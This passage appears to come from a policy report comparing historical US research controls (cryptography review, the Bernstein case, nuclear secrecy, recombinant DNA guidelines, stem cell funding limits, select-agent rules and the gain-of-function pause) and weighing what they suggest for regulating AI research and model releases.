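| Decision-maker | An agency with power to classify | The author, after hearing from the NSA | Commerce Department with other agencies, or the President |
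| Deadline and default decision | 60 days, then the author may publish | No fixed deadline; the author may publish | 90 days, or no limit once the President has the case; publication stays blocked |
| Exemptions | Work with other funding | Not needed | Most printed code |
| Appeal | None in the clause | Committee of five, advisory only | Within the department; no court |

According to Wallerstein, authors had submitted about 46 papers by 1982, and the NSA had raised concerns about two. Landau gives a figure of 35 for that year and also reports changes to two. By January 1988 the total had passed 500, and the NSA would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher left a piece of work unpublished because of the agency's request.

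Researchers appear to have used the system, although Pierce called it a failure in 1984, quoting a 1982 book that said they had all but ignored it. Cryptographers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year in 1982, so 35 submissions was a sizeable share, and they submitted roughly 80 or 90 more each year after that.

The NSA was not satisfied either. It feared that a single "blockbuster" paper could do great damage. A review that correctly clears 499 papers can still fail if the 500th contains the breakthrough it was meant to catch. The agency also feared that reviewing papers while journals were considering them gave it too little protection, because other people would already have copies.

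Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the arrangement. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and few of their papers caused a problem. The NSA, which reviewed the papers, used the science every day. AI research has far more people and papers, and no government agency has the lead in AI that the NSA had in cryptography.

### Bernstein's program

The State Department's arms export rules covered encryption devices and technical data about them, and even a lecture with foreigners in the audience could need a licence. In 1978 the Justice Department told the President's science adviser that the rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private scientists from disclosing their own ideas about cryptography. The memo was not binding, and the rules remained in force. According to a report that Pierce cites, officials had over a hundred unclassified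 papers removed from an optical engineering conference in San Diego in August 1982 by threatening to enforce the rules.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. He submitted it to the State Department in June 1992, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Officials told him he would need a licence to publish the program, the paper explaining its mathematics, or even his instructions in plain English. He spent almost three years trying to find out what the rules covered, then sued in February 1995.

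According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel in 1996 became the first to hold that source code, the text a programmer writes, counts as speech under the First Amendment. That December she ruled that the arms rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Clinton had by then moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which wrote its own licensing rules. Patel struck down the new rules in August 1997, but her order did not take effect while the government appealed.

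In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit agreed with the district judge by two votes to one. The majority found that the encryption export rules burdened scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked proper safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review their final decision. The rules were also inconsistent, since they let Bernstein publish his code in a book but required a licence to export the same text on a floppy disk.

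Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. She called Bernstein's code "text intended for human understanding, albeit in a specialized language", as quoted in *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. She held that a licence requirement may delay speech only for a short, fixed period. The speaker must be able to get a quick decision from a court, where the government has to prove that suppression is necessary.

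The ruling covered source code as cryptographers use it, not all software, so it was narrower than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The court also did not decide whether the government could restrict encryption by means other than discretionary licences.

The opinion never became binding, because in September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. In January 2000 the government changed the rules to exempt publicly available source code, and the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel without rehearing it. Bernstein argued that the new rules still placed too heavy a burden on researchers. At a hearing in 2002, the government's lawyer promised not to enforce parts of the rules, and Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether they were constitutional.

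The Ninth Circuit's opinion was withdrawn, so it is not a precedent. Even if it had survived, it would have bound only federal courts in the western states that the circuit covers. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) accuses the government of softening its rules whenever a court seemed likely to strike them down. The changes gave cryptographers most of the freedom they wanted but left later researchers without a ruling to rely on.

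Peter Junger, a law professor who had brought a suit similar to Bernstein's, says in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that his is now the leading case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

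### Effects on the field

The best-documented effects are delays to individual researchers. Davida was delayed by about two months, Adleman by four or five, and Rivest by more than a year. Bernstein waited seven and a half years from his first application until the January 2000 exemption let him post his program without a licence.

The field as a whole kept growing while the controls were in force. The Ninth Circuit said that civilian cryptography had blossomed over the previous twenty years. Landau, a computer scientist, wrote in 1988 that her colleagues' early fears of suppression and lost civilian funding had not come true. Neither observation shows that the controls were harmless, because nobody knows how fast the field would have grown without them.

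Evidence of self-censorship comes mainly from the people affected. Some computer scientists said that even voluntary review had a chilling effect, and Pierce mentions one who turned down an NSF grant because he feared NSA control of his research. These accounts are believable, but nobody counted how many researchers changed their plans.

There is also no reliable count of cryptographers or companies that moved abroad because of the controls. The Shamir case does show that good work was already happening in other countries, and American licences couldn't prevent it, although they could slow the spread of American ideas.

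The effect on product security is easier to establish, at least for the 1990s. To get export approval, American companies often sold versions of their products with shorter keys (the secret numbers that unlock a message). A 56-bit key, the US government's standard at the time, has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, a common limit for exports. Some of this weak encryption stayed in software long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many web browsers and servers into using it. Critics had also charged in 1977 that the NSA made the government's own standard just weak enough for the agency to break, but this was only a suspicion at the time.

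The benefits of holding back papers are harder to judge, because the NSA does not publish which foreign codes it can read. Codebreaking had great value. In 1972, for example, American diplomats negotiating an arms treaty knew the Soviet position from intercepted messages. But this does not show that holding back a particular academic paper preserved any of that advantage.

### Information that is secret from birth

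Nuclear physics offers better evidence that secrecy can work. In 1940 physicists led by Leo Szilard voluntarily withheld papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. A history that Mark and Scher quote suggests the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

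Congress later made nuclear secrecy compulsory through the Atomic Energy Act. The Act makes weapons design information secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out without access to government documents. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most classified information becomes secret only when an official decides it should be.

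The government tested this rule in court in 1979. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". A federal judge blocked publication, reasoning that free speech could not extend to information that might destroy the right to life. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case because there was no longer a secret to protect.

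The Supreme Court has therefore never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, and the judge's order binds no other court. The case also shows a practical limit of prior restraint, because an order against one publisher can't keep information secret once somebody else has it. On the internet, information could reach others within minutes.

### Applying the cases to AI

Mark and Scher divide AI into parts that a court would probably treat differently. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that people write to train and run models. Engineers read these programs, discuss them and study them in university courses, as Bernstein's colleagues did with Snuffle. A company's secret code might get less protection than an academic's, because restricting it would limit academic freedom less.

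Mark and Scher think weights probably get no protection, because a model may have trillions of them and people do not discuss ideas by exchanging individual numbers. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect. The court's holding was about source code, so it supports their argument less than they suggest. A university's lawyer could also reply that scientists share weights so that others can check their findings, which is closer to publishing than to selling a machine.

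On this analysis, requiring a licence to release model weights would be much easier to defend than banning a research paper. If officials classified AI research and stopped someone from publishing it, courts would treat the order as a classic prior restraint, which they presume unconstitutional. To win, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That standard is associated with the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War.

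Judges in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher noted in 2025 that AI had caused no comparable destruction. They found no clear precedent for banning a publication over a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. An American law that copied the draft treaty's ban on publishing forbidden methods would face this test. A ban on a paper showing how to make training 5% cheaper would almost certainly fail it, since any harm would depend on many later steps by other people.

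Requiring approval for model releases is easier to defend legally because the government can present it as control of a product's behaviour. Courts have upheld rules on software that helps people make untraceable guns or simulates nuclear reactors, usually because the rules targeted what the software did. A rule that does not depend on the content of speech only has to be substantially related to an important government purpose, while one that depends on content has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose.

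A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon depends on content, so a court might apply the stricter standard. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. They point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. They expect the argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

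Legal scholars disagree about how much free-speech protection AI outputs deserve. Mark and Scher believe that text people produce with a chatbot is probably protected, as an amplified form of their own speech. Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* takes the opposite position. If courts agree with him, officials will have more freedom to set conditions on what models may output. Eugene Volokh, by contrast, notes that the Supreme Court has protected even foreign propaganda because Americans have a right to receive it. A ban on releasing a model might then infringe its users' rights, even if the model and its weights have no protection of their own.

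Mark and Scher may also be too confident about approval schemes. They write that a licence for speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a government that has to justify any refusal. The 2024 model bill's 60-day deadline and right of appeal to the courts would have met some of these conditions. But the bill required developers to show that their models were safe, as almost every AI licensing proposal does. If a court decided that releasing a model was speech, officials would have to prove that the model was dangerous, and the main advantage of requiring permission in advance would largely disappear.

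## Grant conditions for recombinant DNA and stem cell research

The secrecy clause in Leonard Adleman's cryptography grant bound him only because he accepted the funding. American biologists have worked under similar grant conditions for fifty years. The rules on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, began strict and loosened as evidence came in. A 2001 rule on stem cells stayed the same for more than seven years while the science changed. Both worked mainly through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, and neither applied to companies that took no federal money.

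### From a moratorium to guidelines

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, worked on joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Nobody knew how organisms carrying such combinations would behave. *Trust in Science* describes how people worried particularly about genes for antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins and viruses that can cause cancer. Much of the work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so people could imagine an altered strain leaving the laboratory inside a researcher.

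On 26 July 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked. The other would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose method of cloning genes had made much of this work possible, also signed the letter.

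The pause was voluntary and lasted about seven months. Scientists then met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). They agreed that containment should be part of an experiment's design and should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. *CRISPR as agent* describes the meeting's most important result as a set of four levels of physical containment. Most experiments could resume with suitable precautions, but the scientists still considered a few too dangerous.

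The NIH turned these recommendations into binding guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines set levels of containment ranging from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest viruses. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

### Four tiers of permission

The first guidelines had almost no exemptions. A revision in December 1978 added them and let the NIH's director waive the prohibitions, which produced four tiers:

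| Tier | Example | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Cloning the gene for botulinum toxin | Nobody could, without a waiver |
| Reviewed case by case | A request for a waiver from a prohibition | NIH director, advised by a national committee |
| Approved locally | Putting most animal genes into laboratory *E. coli* | A biosafety committee at the researcher's institution |
| Exempt | Returning a bacterium's own DNA to the same strain | Nobody |

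The national body was the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which the NIH had set up in 1974. It discussed waivers in public and advised on changes to the guidelines. The local committees handled most applications, so the national committee could spend its time on unusual cases.

The guidelines are still a "term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026). If a university takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research, all its recombinant DNA projects must comply, whoever pays for them. The whole university could lose its funding if one project breaks the rules, so a professor with a private grant needs the same approval as her colleagues.

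Companies without NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines, although many said they would. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered private work, but passed none. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city.

The rules affected competing teams unequally in the race to make human insulin. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a military laboratory in England because its plan for cloning the human insulin gene required the highest level of containment. The attempt failed when rat DNA contaminated the samples. That year Genentech and its partners at a California hospital made human insulin in bacteria, using genes they had assembled from chemicals. The strictest rules did not cover synthetic genes, which probably helped Genentech more than its private funding did, since its hospital partners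 depended on public grants.

### How the exemptions grew

Researchers could test some of the original fears directly. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even if it carried foreign genes. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse virus into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. Their results, published in 1979, showed that the altered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

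The mouse experiment was safety research, but it had to wait for a maximum-containment laboratory because the guidelines were based on the assumed danger it was meant to measure. An exemption for safety research would have been hard to defend here, since the experiment could have done harm if the fears had been right. Reserving a secure laboratory for such tests from the start would have been a better way to get the answer sooner.

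The 1978 revision exempted about a third of recombinant DNA experiments. In January 1980 the NIH ended advance approval for most work with K-12, which made up roughly 80% of the field's experiments. Researchers only had to register this work with their local committee, and by 1982 most of it was fully exempt. The hypothetical team described earlier more than doubled its yearly output when four in five of its experiments were exempt.

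In 1982 the committee rejected a proposal from two scientists to make the guidelines voluntary. No one has traced an outbreak to a recombinant organism from this period, but that alone does not prove the early rules were unnecessary, because containment may have prevented one. The mouse experiment is stronger evidence for loosening the rules because it tested the hazard directly.

The NIH's role as a funder probably helped. Funders get credit for discoveries as well as blame for accidents, so they have a reason to care about the benefit *B* that many reviewers ignore. This role could also have made the NIH too lenient, which is one reason the committee included members of the public and met openly.

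### Gene therapy and the end of case-by-case review

As the committee reviewed fewer ordinary experiments, it turned to human gene transfer, which means putting genes into patients. It discussed the first approved gene therapy trial, which treated a four-year-old girl with an immune disorder in 1990. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, also had to clear each trial. In 1997 the NIH gave up its own power to approve or refuse trials, but the committee continued to review them in public.

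Having two reviewers did not guarantee better oversight. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, the NIH found that researchers using the same type of virus as in his trial had promptly reported to it only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. The NIH already required these reports but had not enforced the requirement well.

The committee withdrew from case-by-case review in two steps. NIH (2016) adopted advice from the Institute of Medicine, an independent body of experts, and narrowed the criteria for public review. NIH (2022) explains that the local boards at a trial's first sites then had to state in writing whether they thought the committee should review it. The director could also send a trial to the committee if it raised significant scientific, social or ethical concerns, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Proposed Changes to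 the NIH Guidelines for Human Gene Transfer Experiments*.

In August 2018 NIH's *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018) proposed ending these reviews altogether, mainly because existing regulation already captured much of what researchers had to report to NIH. Officials also wanted to treat gene transfer like other clinical research, which had a well-developed system of oversight. NIH made the change final on 26 April 2019 (NIH, 2019). The agency stopped registering trials and collecting their safety reports, and renamed the committee to reflect a broader role in advising on new technologies, according to its answers to researchers' questions (NIH, 2019).

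Local biosafety committees still had to approve the trials, but Bioethics Today notes that the committees would no longer examine consent forms or monitor a project after patients received the genes. Young reports that some of the 43 public comments supported the change and some opposed it, and that the NIH also closed its national database of gene transfer studies. The FDA reviews applications confidentially, so researchers lost a public discussion that other teams could learn from. The NIH could have dropped the duplicate review and kept the database.

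A review body can therefore retire its own rules, but this one did so slowly. Exempting most laboratory work took about six years. Case-by-case review of gene therapy lasted almost thirty years and ended only once officials were confident that another regulator was doing the same job.

### Rewriting the trigger

The NIH began working to replace the guidelines in September 2025, nearly 50 years after the first version (NIH, 2025). In its *Request for Comment* (2026), the agency invited responses to a draft until 19 October 2026. It planned to publish a final policy that autumn (NIH, 2026).

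The existing guidelines apply to work with recombinant or synthetic DNA, whether or not the resulting organism is dangerous. They may cover a laboratory that adds a harmless gene to a harmless microbe but not one that grows a natural disease-causing bacterium. The draft would cover natural agents that cause disease in humans, as well as toxins and genetically modified cells, where they pose a known or potential risk to human health. It would drop modified plants.

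The draft would also let one or a few members of a local committee approve certain lower-risk experiments, such as those with well-characterised cell lines. The current guidelines require the full committee to approve them. If a committee meets once a month, an application waits about two weeks on average for the next meeting, which is the length of one experiment in the earlier example. Institutions would have to post all their incident reports online, where other laboratories could learn from them. At present, people can get the reports sent to the NIH through freedom of information requests.

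### A date for stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers hoped to use them to study disease and grow replacement tissue. Deriving the cells destroyed an embryo, and a 1995 law barred federal money for research that did so. Thomson had used money from Geron, a biotechnology company.

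Once someone has derived a stem cell line, its cells can keep dividing in the laboratory, and other researchers can use them. In August 2000, under President Clinton, the NIH published guidelines for funding research on existing lines. After taking office, President George W. Bush put applications under those guidelines on hold. On 9 August 2001 he announced that federal grants could pay for research only on lines that existed by that date.

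The compromise avoided rewarding anyone for destroying more embryos. It was also the first policy under which the NIH funded this research. Scientists could still use private or state money to study newer lines, and no federal agency reviewed those projects.

| Design choice | Recombinant DNA guidelines | Stem cell rule of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Recombinant DNA work at an institution with NIH money for it | Using federal money for embryonic stem cell research |
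| Decision-maker | Local committee; NIH for unusual cases | The President, who set the date |
| Deadline and default decision | None set; work that needs approval stays blocked | No case-by-case decision; newer lines stay ineligible |
| Exemptions | Low-risk classes of experiment | Work with private or state money |
| Conditions attached | Containment matched to risk | Existing lines only; separate accounts and laboratories for other lines |
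| How it changed | Revisions as evidence came in | A new President replaced it |

Bush said that more than 60 lines existed, but only about 20 ever became available to researchers. Mouse cells used to help the human cells grow had contaminated most of the lines, so few were suitable for treating patients. Laboratories soon learned to derive cleaner lines and lines that carried particular diseases, but federal grants could not pay for work on any of these new lines.

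The rule also burdened laboratories with mixed funding. A researcher who used federal money for an approved line and private money for a newer one had to keep the two projects separate, including their equipment. Fred Gage, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told *The Scientist* that he was limiting his work in the field because of the time and resources it took ("Bush and Science at Loggerheads").

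### Measuring the loss

It is hard to tell how much research the rule prevented, because nobody knows what Americans would have published without it. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated this by comparing stem cell research with RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had made major discoveries in both fields in 1998, and both spread abroad at similar rates before 2001. No comparable policy affected RNA interference, and few researchers could easily move from one field to the other.

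The team started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a 2001 NIH report, and about 50 on RNA interference. It then counted later papers that cited them, separating American from foreign authors. Suppose Americans and foreigners each wrote 50 follow-up papers a year in each field before the rule. If Americans later wrote 30 stem cell papers for every 50 foreign ones, while the two groups remained equal in RNA interference, the estimated loss of American stem cell papers would be 40%.

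The actual estimate was that American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. The loss was greatest in the early years:

| Period | American stem cell output compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002 to 2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004 to 2007 | 29% lower |

By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. These percentages measure American output relative to foreign output, after allowing for the trend in RNA interference, so American laboratories did not necessarily publish fewer papers than before.

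Some of the loss cannot be due to the rule itself. Furman and colleagues assume that a paper takes six months to a year to appear, so few papers from 2001 could reflect an announcement made that August. They attribute the early decline partly to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when scientists did not know whether the government would fund the field at all. Uncertainty about a future rule can apparently slow research about as much as the rule does.

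The result also depends on the comparison group. It was similar when the team used papers from the same journals, but much weaker when it used research on adult and animal stem cells. Furman and colleagues reject the second comparison because discouraged researchers could have switched to those cells. They are probably right, but if many did switch, the total loss to biology was smaller than the loss to embryonic stem cell research. The study measured citations, so it cannot show whether any patient waited longer for a cure.

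An earlier study by Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick, which identified papers by keyword, also found that the American share began to decline in 2001. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an article in The Scientist, viewed the policy more favourably, arguing that the restriction had increased total funding for stem cell research by prompting states, companies and donors to step in. Both claims could be true, because raising money and building separate laboratories takes years. Research also may not grow in proportion to funding if some of the money pays for duplicate equipment, such as a second microscope.

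### Who could work around the rule

Researchers at the 25 leading American universities lost an average of about 33% of their expected output, compared with 46% at other institutions, and the leading universities recovered almost completely. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards, perhaps because partners abroad could use lines that American grants excluded.

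Furman and colleagues think private funding for human embryonic stem cell research roughly matched federal funding after 2001, though exact figures are hard to find. That was possible partly because the field was small. In 2005, federal agencies spent only about $24 million on it, out of some $550 million for stem cell research of all kinds.

State money came too late to start the recovery in American output. New Jersey, the first state to award research grants, did so in December 2005, more than a year after output had begun to rebound, and most states had paid out little by 2007. California's programme later grew into a $12 billion agency (Jensen 2026, *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency*). In September 2026 it rejected a $12 million clinical trial that its scientific reviewers had scored at 90 out of 100, because staff did not think scientific merit alone justified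 the investment.

A grant condition therefore moved research towards people with other funding. A scientist at a less wealthy university might have had a better idea than anyone at Harvard but no donor to pay for a second laboratory.

### Criteria instead of a date

President Obama ended the 2001 rule in March 2009. The NIH began to judge stem cell lines by how researchers had obtained them, including whether the embryo's donors had consented, and approved the first ones that December. Under criteria like these, a better line could qualify regardless of when researchers made it.

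The list has been closed again since January 2026, when NIH (2026) paused reviews of new lines while it considered whether research still needed embryonic cells. Scientists can now turn adult cells into stem cells with similar abilities, and requests to add embryonic lines had declined. Researchers with NIH grants may still use the 503 approved lines, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to disease.

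The International Society for Stem Cell Research, which represents nearly 5,000 people, objected to the pause in its response to the NIH. A federation of biology societies also asked the agency to lift the pause (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*). The immediate harm to research is probably much smaller than in 2001, because the list of eligible lines is longer and the NIH had added nothing to it since December 2023. But the harm will grow if somebody develops a much better line that federal grants cannot support.

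Grant conditions are easy to change because the government can alter what it funds without passing a law. That helped the recombinant DNA guidelines keep up with evidence, but it also means that an election can change the rules partway through a five-year study. The first Trump administration restricted research on fetal tissue from abortions, the Biden administration lifted the restrictions, and the second Trump administration banned NIH funding for such research in January 2026. The NIH funded only 77 projects involving the tissue in 2024, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*.

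### How far a grant condition could reach AI

Most frontier models come from companies that do not need research grants to train them. A condition on federal AI grants would therefore miss much of the work that people worry about most. If a tenth of a field's research depended on such grants, and a condition cut that part by 40%, total output would fall by 4%. The fall could be smaller if some researchers continued their work at companies.

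The government could try to reach private work by making a condition apply to everything an institution does, as the recombinant DNA guidelines do. A July 2026 policy that bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a microbe more harmful, also requires funded institutions to monitor some work that others pay for, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). This works on universities because they cannot afford to lose federal money, but an AI company could turn down the grant.

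University researchers would be most affected, including many who test the companies' models for dangerous behaviour. Stanford's ethics review is light enough that this may not matter much. A federal rule that limited grants to research on AI models released before a certain date would do more harm, because within a year or two grant recipients would be studying systems that few people still used.

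Exemptions would also be harder to extend in AI. K-12 changed little from year to year, so every experiment added to what scientists knew about its safety. Companies replace their leading AI models within months, and a test showing that one model is harmless may reveal little about the next. An AI committee could still exempt methods that stay the same, such as asking a model questions without changing it, and might make more progress that way than by certifying individual models as safe.

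## Dangerous pathogens: registration, a funding pause and waivers

Grant conditions do not bind laboratories that pay for their own work, so Congress made registration compulsory for all research on the microbes most useful to a bioterrorist, whoever funds it. The government still regulates experiments that might make a microbe more dangerous mainly through grant conditions, which it has rewritten repeatedly since 2014.

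### Registered laboratories and cleared staff

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria. The supplier sent them, then became suspicious when he called to complain about the delay. No law prohibited him from owning plague bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud instead. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the US rules on "select agents" to this case. Select agents are microbes and toxins that the government lists as severe threats to people, animals or plants, such as the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus and ricin.

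At first, a laboratory had to register only if it sent or received a select agent. In 2001, anthrax spores sent through the mail to several addresses made 22 people ill, five of whom died. The FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held the strain, but the list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had kept its stock since before April 1997 had never needed to register. Congress closed this gap with laws in 2001 and 2002.

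A laboratory must now register before it may possess, use or transfer a select agent. It gives the government the name and fingerprints of everyone who needs access, and the Attorney General checks them. The law bars several groups, including fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes, users of illegal drugs and most nationals of countries the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. By the end of 2012, over 400 facilities were registered and more than 13,000 people had access.

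Most of the waiting comes at the start, because once the government has cleared a laboratory and its staff, they can run most experiments without asking again. A few experiments need separate approval. For example, geneticists often give bacteria a gene for drug resistance so that they can pick out the cells they have altered, but they need permission to do this to a select agent if it could make a useful drug fail.

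Researchers can wait months to get into a laboratory for the first time, however. *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, needed about a month to get into a top-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months to get into even a lower-security laboratory for training. Some of that delay was due to the Army's own rules, which go further than the law. Hensley's team had also spent nine months trying to get a sample from Germany of a virus that had killed an American soldier.

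### Fewer papers for the money

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) is the best attempt to measure the effect on research. It compares papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002, and uses *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia but is not a select agent, as a comparison.

By most measures, select-agent research grew. Researchers published more papers, newcomers joined and more organisations worked together. But funding grew faster than the number of papers:

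| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million afterwards | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (comparison) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so something other than the select-agent rules was raising costs. Dividing the other two figures by 1.5 to adjust for this leaves a cost increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax papers and 1.5 times for Ebola papers.

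The rules may not explain all of that either, because they came with a large increase in funding. Annual biodefence spending at the main federal institute for infectious diseases rose from about $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion from 2004. Some funding of this kind goes to buildings, newcomers who take years to publish, and vaccine development, which produces few papers. If funding rises eightfold and the number of papers triples, papers per dollar fall by more than 60% even without new regulation. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable increase, so comparing with it doesn't correct for the effect of funding. A better comparison would be a pathogen that received the same money but no new rules, but one would be hard to find because the government funded and regulated these pathogens for the same reason.

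Interviews suggest the rules caused part of the increase. Some scientists told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. They also had to spend research money on guards, cameras and walls, and record the exact volume of a sample whenever they moved it between containers.

The effect on collaboration was mixed. Americans wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola. They wrote fewer on anthrax, but only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, which is the research the rules restrict least. Laboratories may have avoided foreign partners more than the law required, or the decline may have had another cause. Authors also left select-agent research faster than before, but authors studying *Klebsiella* did not leave their field faster.

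Counting papers misses projects that nobody started. Berger (2018) collected case studies of less visible losses, such as abandoned research and missed chances to train young scientists. In 2011, however, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall called the oversight of American life science "functional and robust" in *Bioterrorism* and thought that only ideas and money limited the pace of discovery.

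Nobody knows how many attacks the rules have prevented. A trained microbiologist can still isolate many select agents from nature. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from an Army scientist whose job involved working with anthrax, so he would have had access under a registration system too.

### The pause of October 2014

Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe a new ability, and the controversial ones may make it spread more easily or do more harm. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported that they had altered bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. They wanted to learn which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Critics feared an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic, and the fear grew in 2014 when federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, according to *U.S. lifts funding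 ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017).

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new and continuing funding for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Officials asked scientists who already had their money to stop such work voluntarily. Tests on naturally occurring viruses could continue unless the tests were likely to have the same effect.

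The pause stopped 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. To continue, a researcher needed a waiver from the head of the funding agency, who could grant one if the research was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

This test was strange because it covered the urgency of the benefit but not the probability of an accident. By the inequality given earlier, a project with a modest benefit is worth permitting if the chance of harm is small enough. Under the waiver test, such a project would have to stop unless its leader could successfully argue that the pause did not cover it.

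MERS research shows why waivers were necessary. The virus does not make ordinary mice ill, so scientists may have to adapt it to mice before they can test a vaccine in them. Adapting the virus makes it more harmful to a mammal, even though the purpose is to protect people.

The first waivers came within about two months. Francis Collins, then the NIH director, later said that the agency had let ten of the 21 projects resume, five on influenza and five on MERS. A waiver rate of nearly half suggests either that officials were willing to listen or that the original rule was too broad.

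The other 11 projects had no end date to plan around. According to Burki, the NIH had said that the pause would last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" had produced a new policy, which took 38 months. If all 11 projects waited throughout, they lost about 35 years of funded work between them, though some teams may have redesigned their experiments or moved to other subjects.

The NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017. Researchers still had to resubmit their proposals, and some of the work was out of date by then, according to Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*. Officials had not yet decided what to do about a handful of influenza and MERS studies.

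### Three projects in five years

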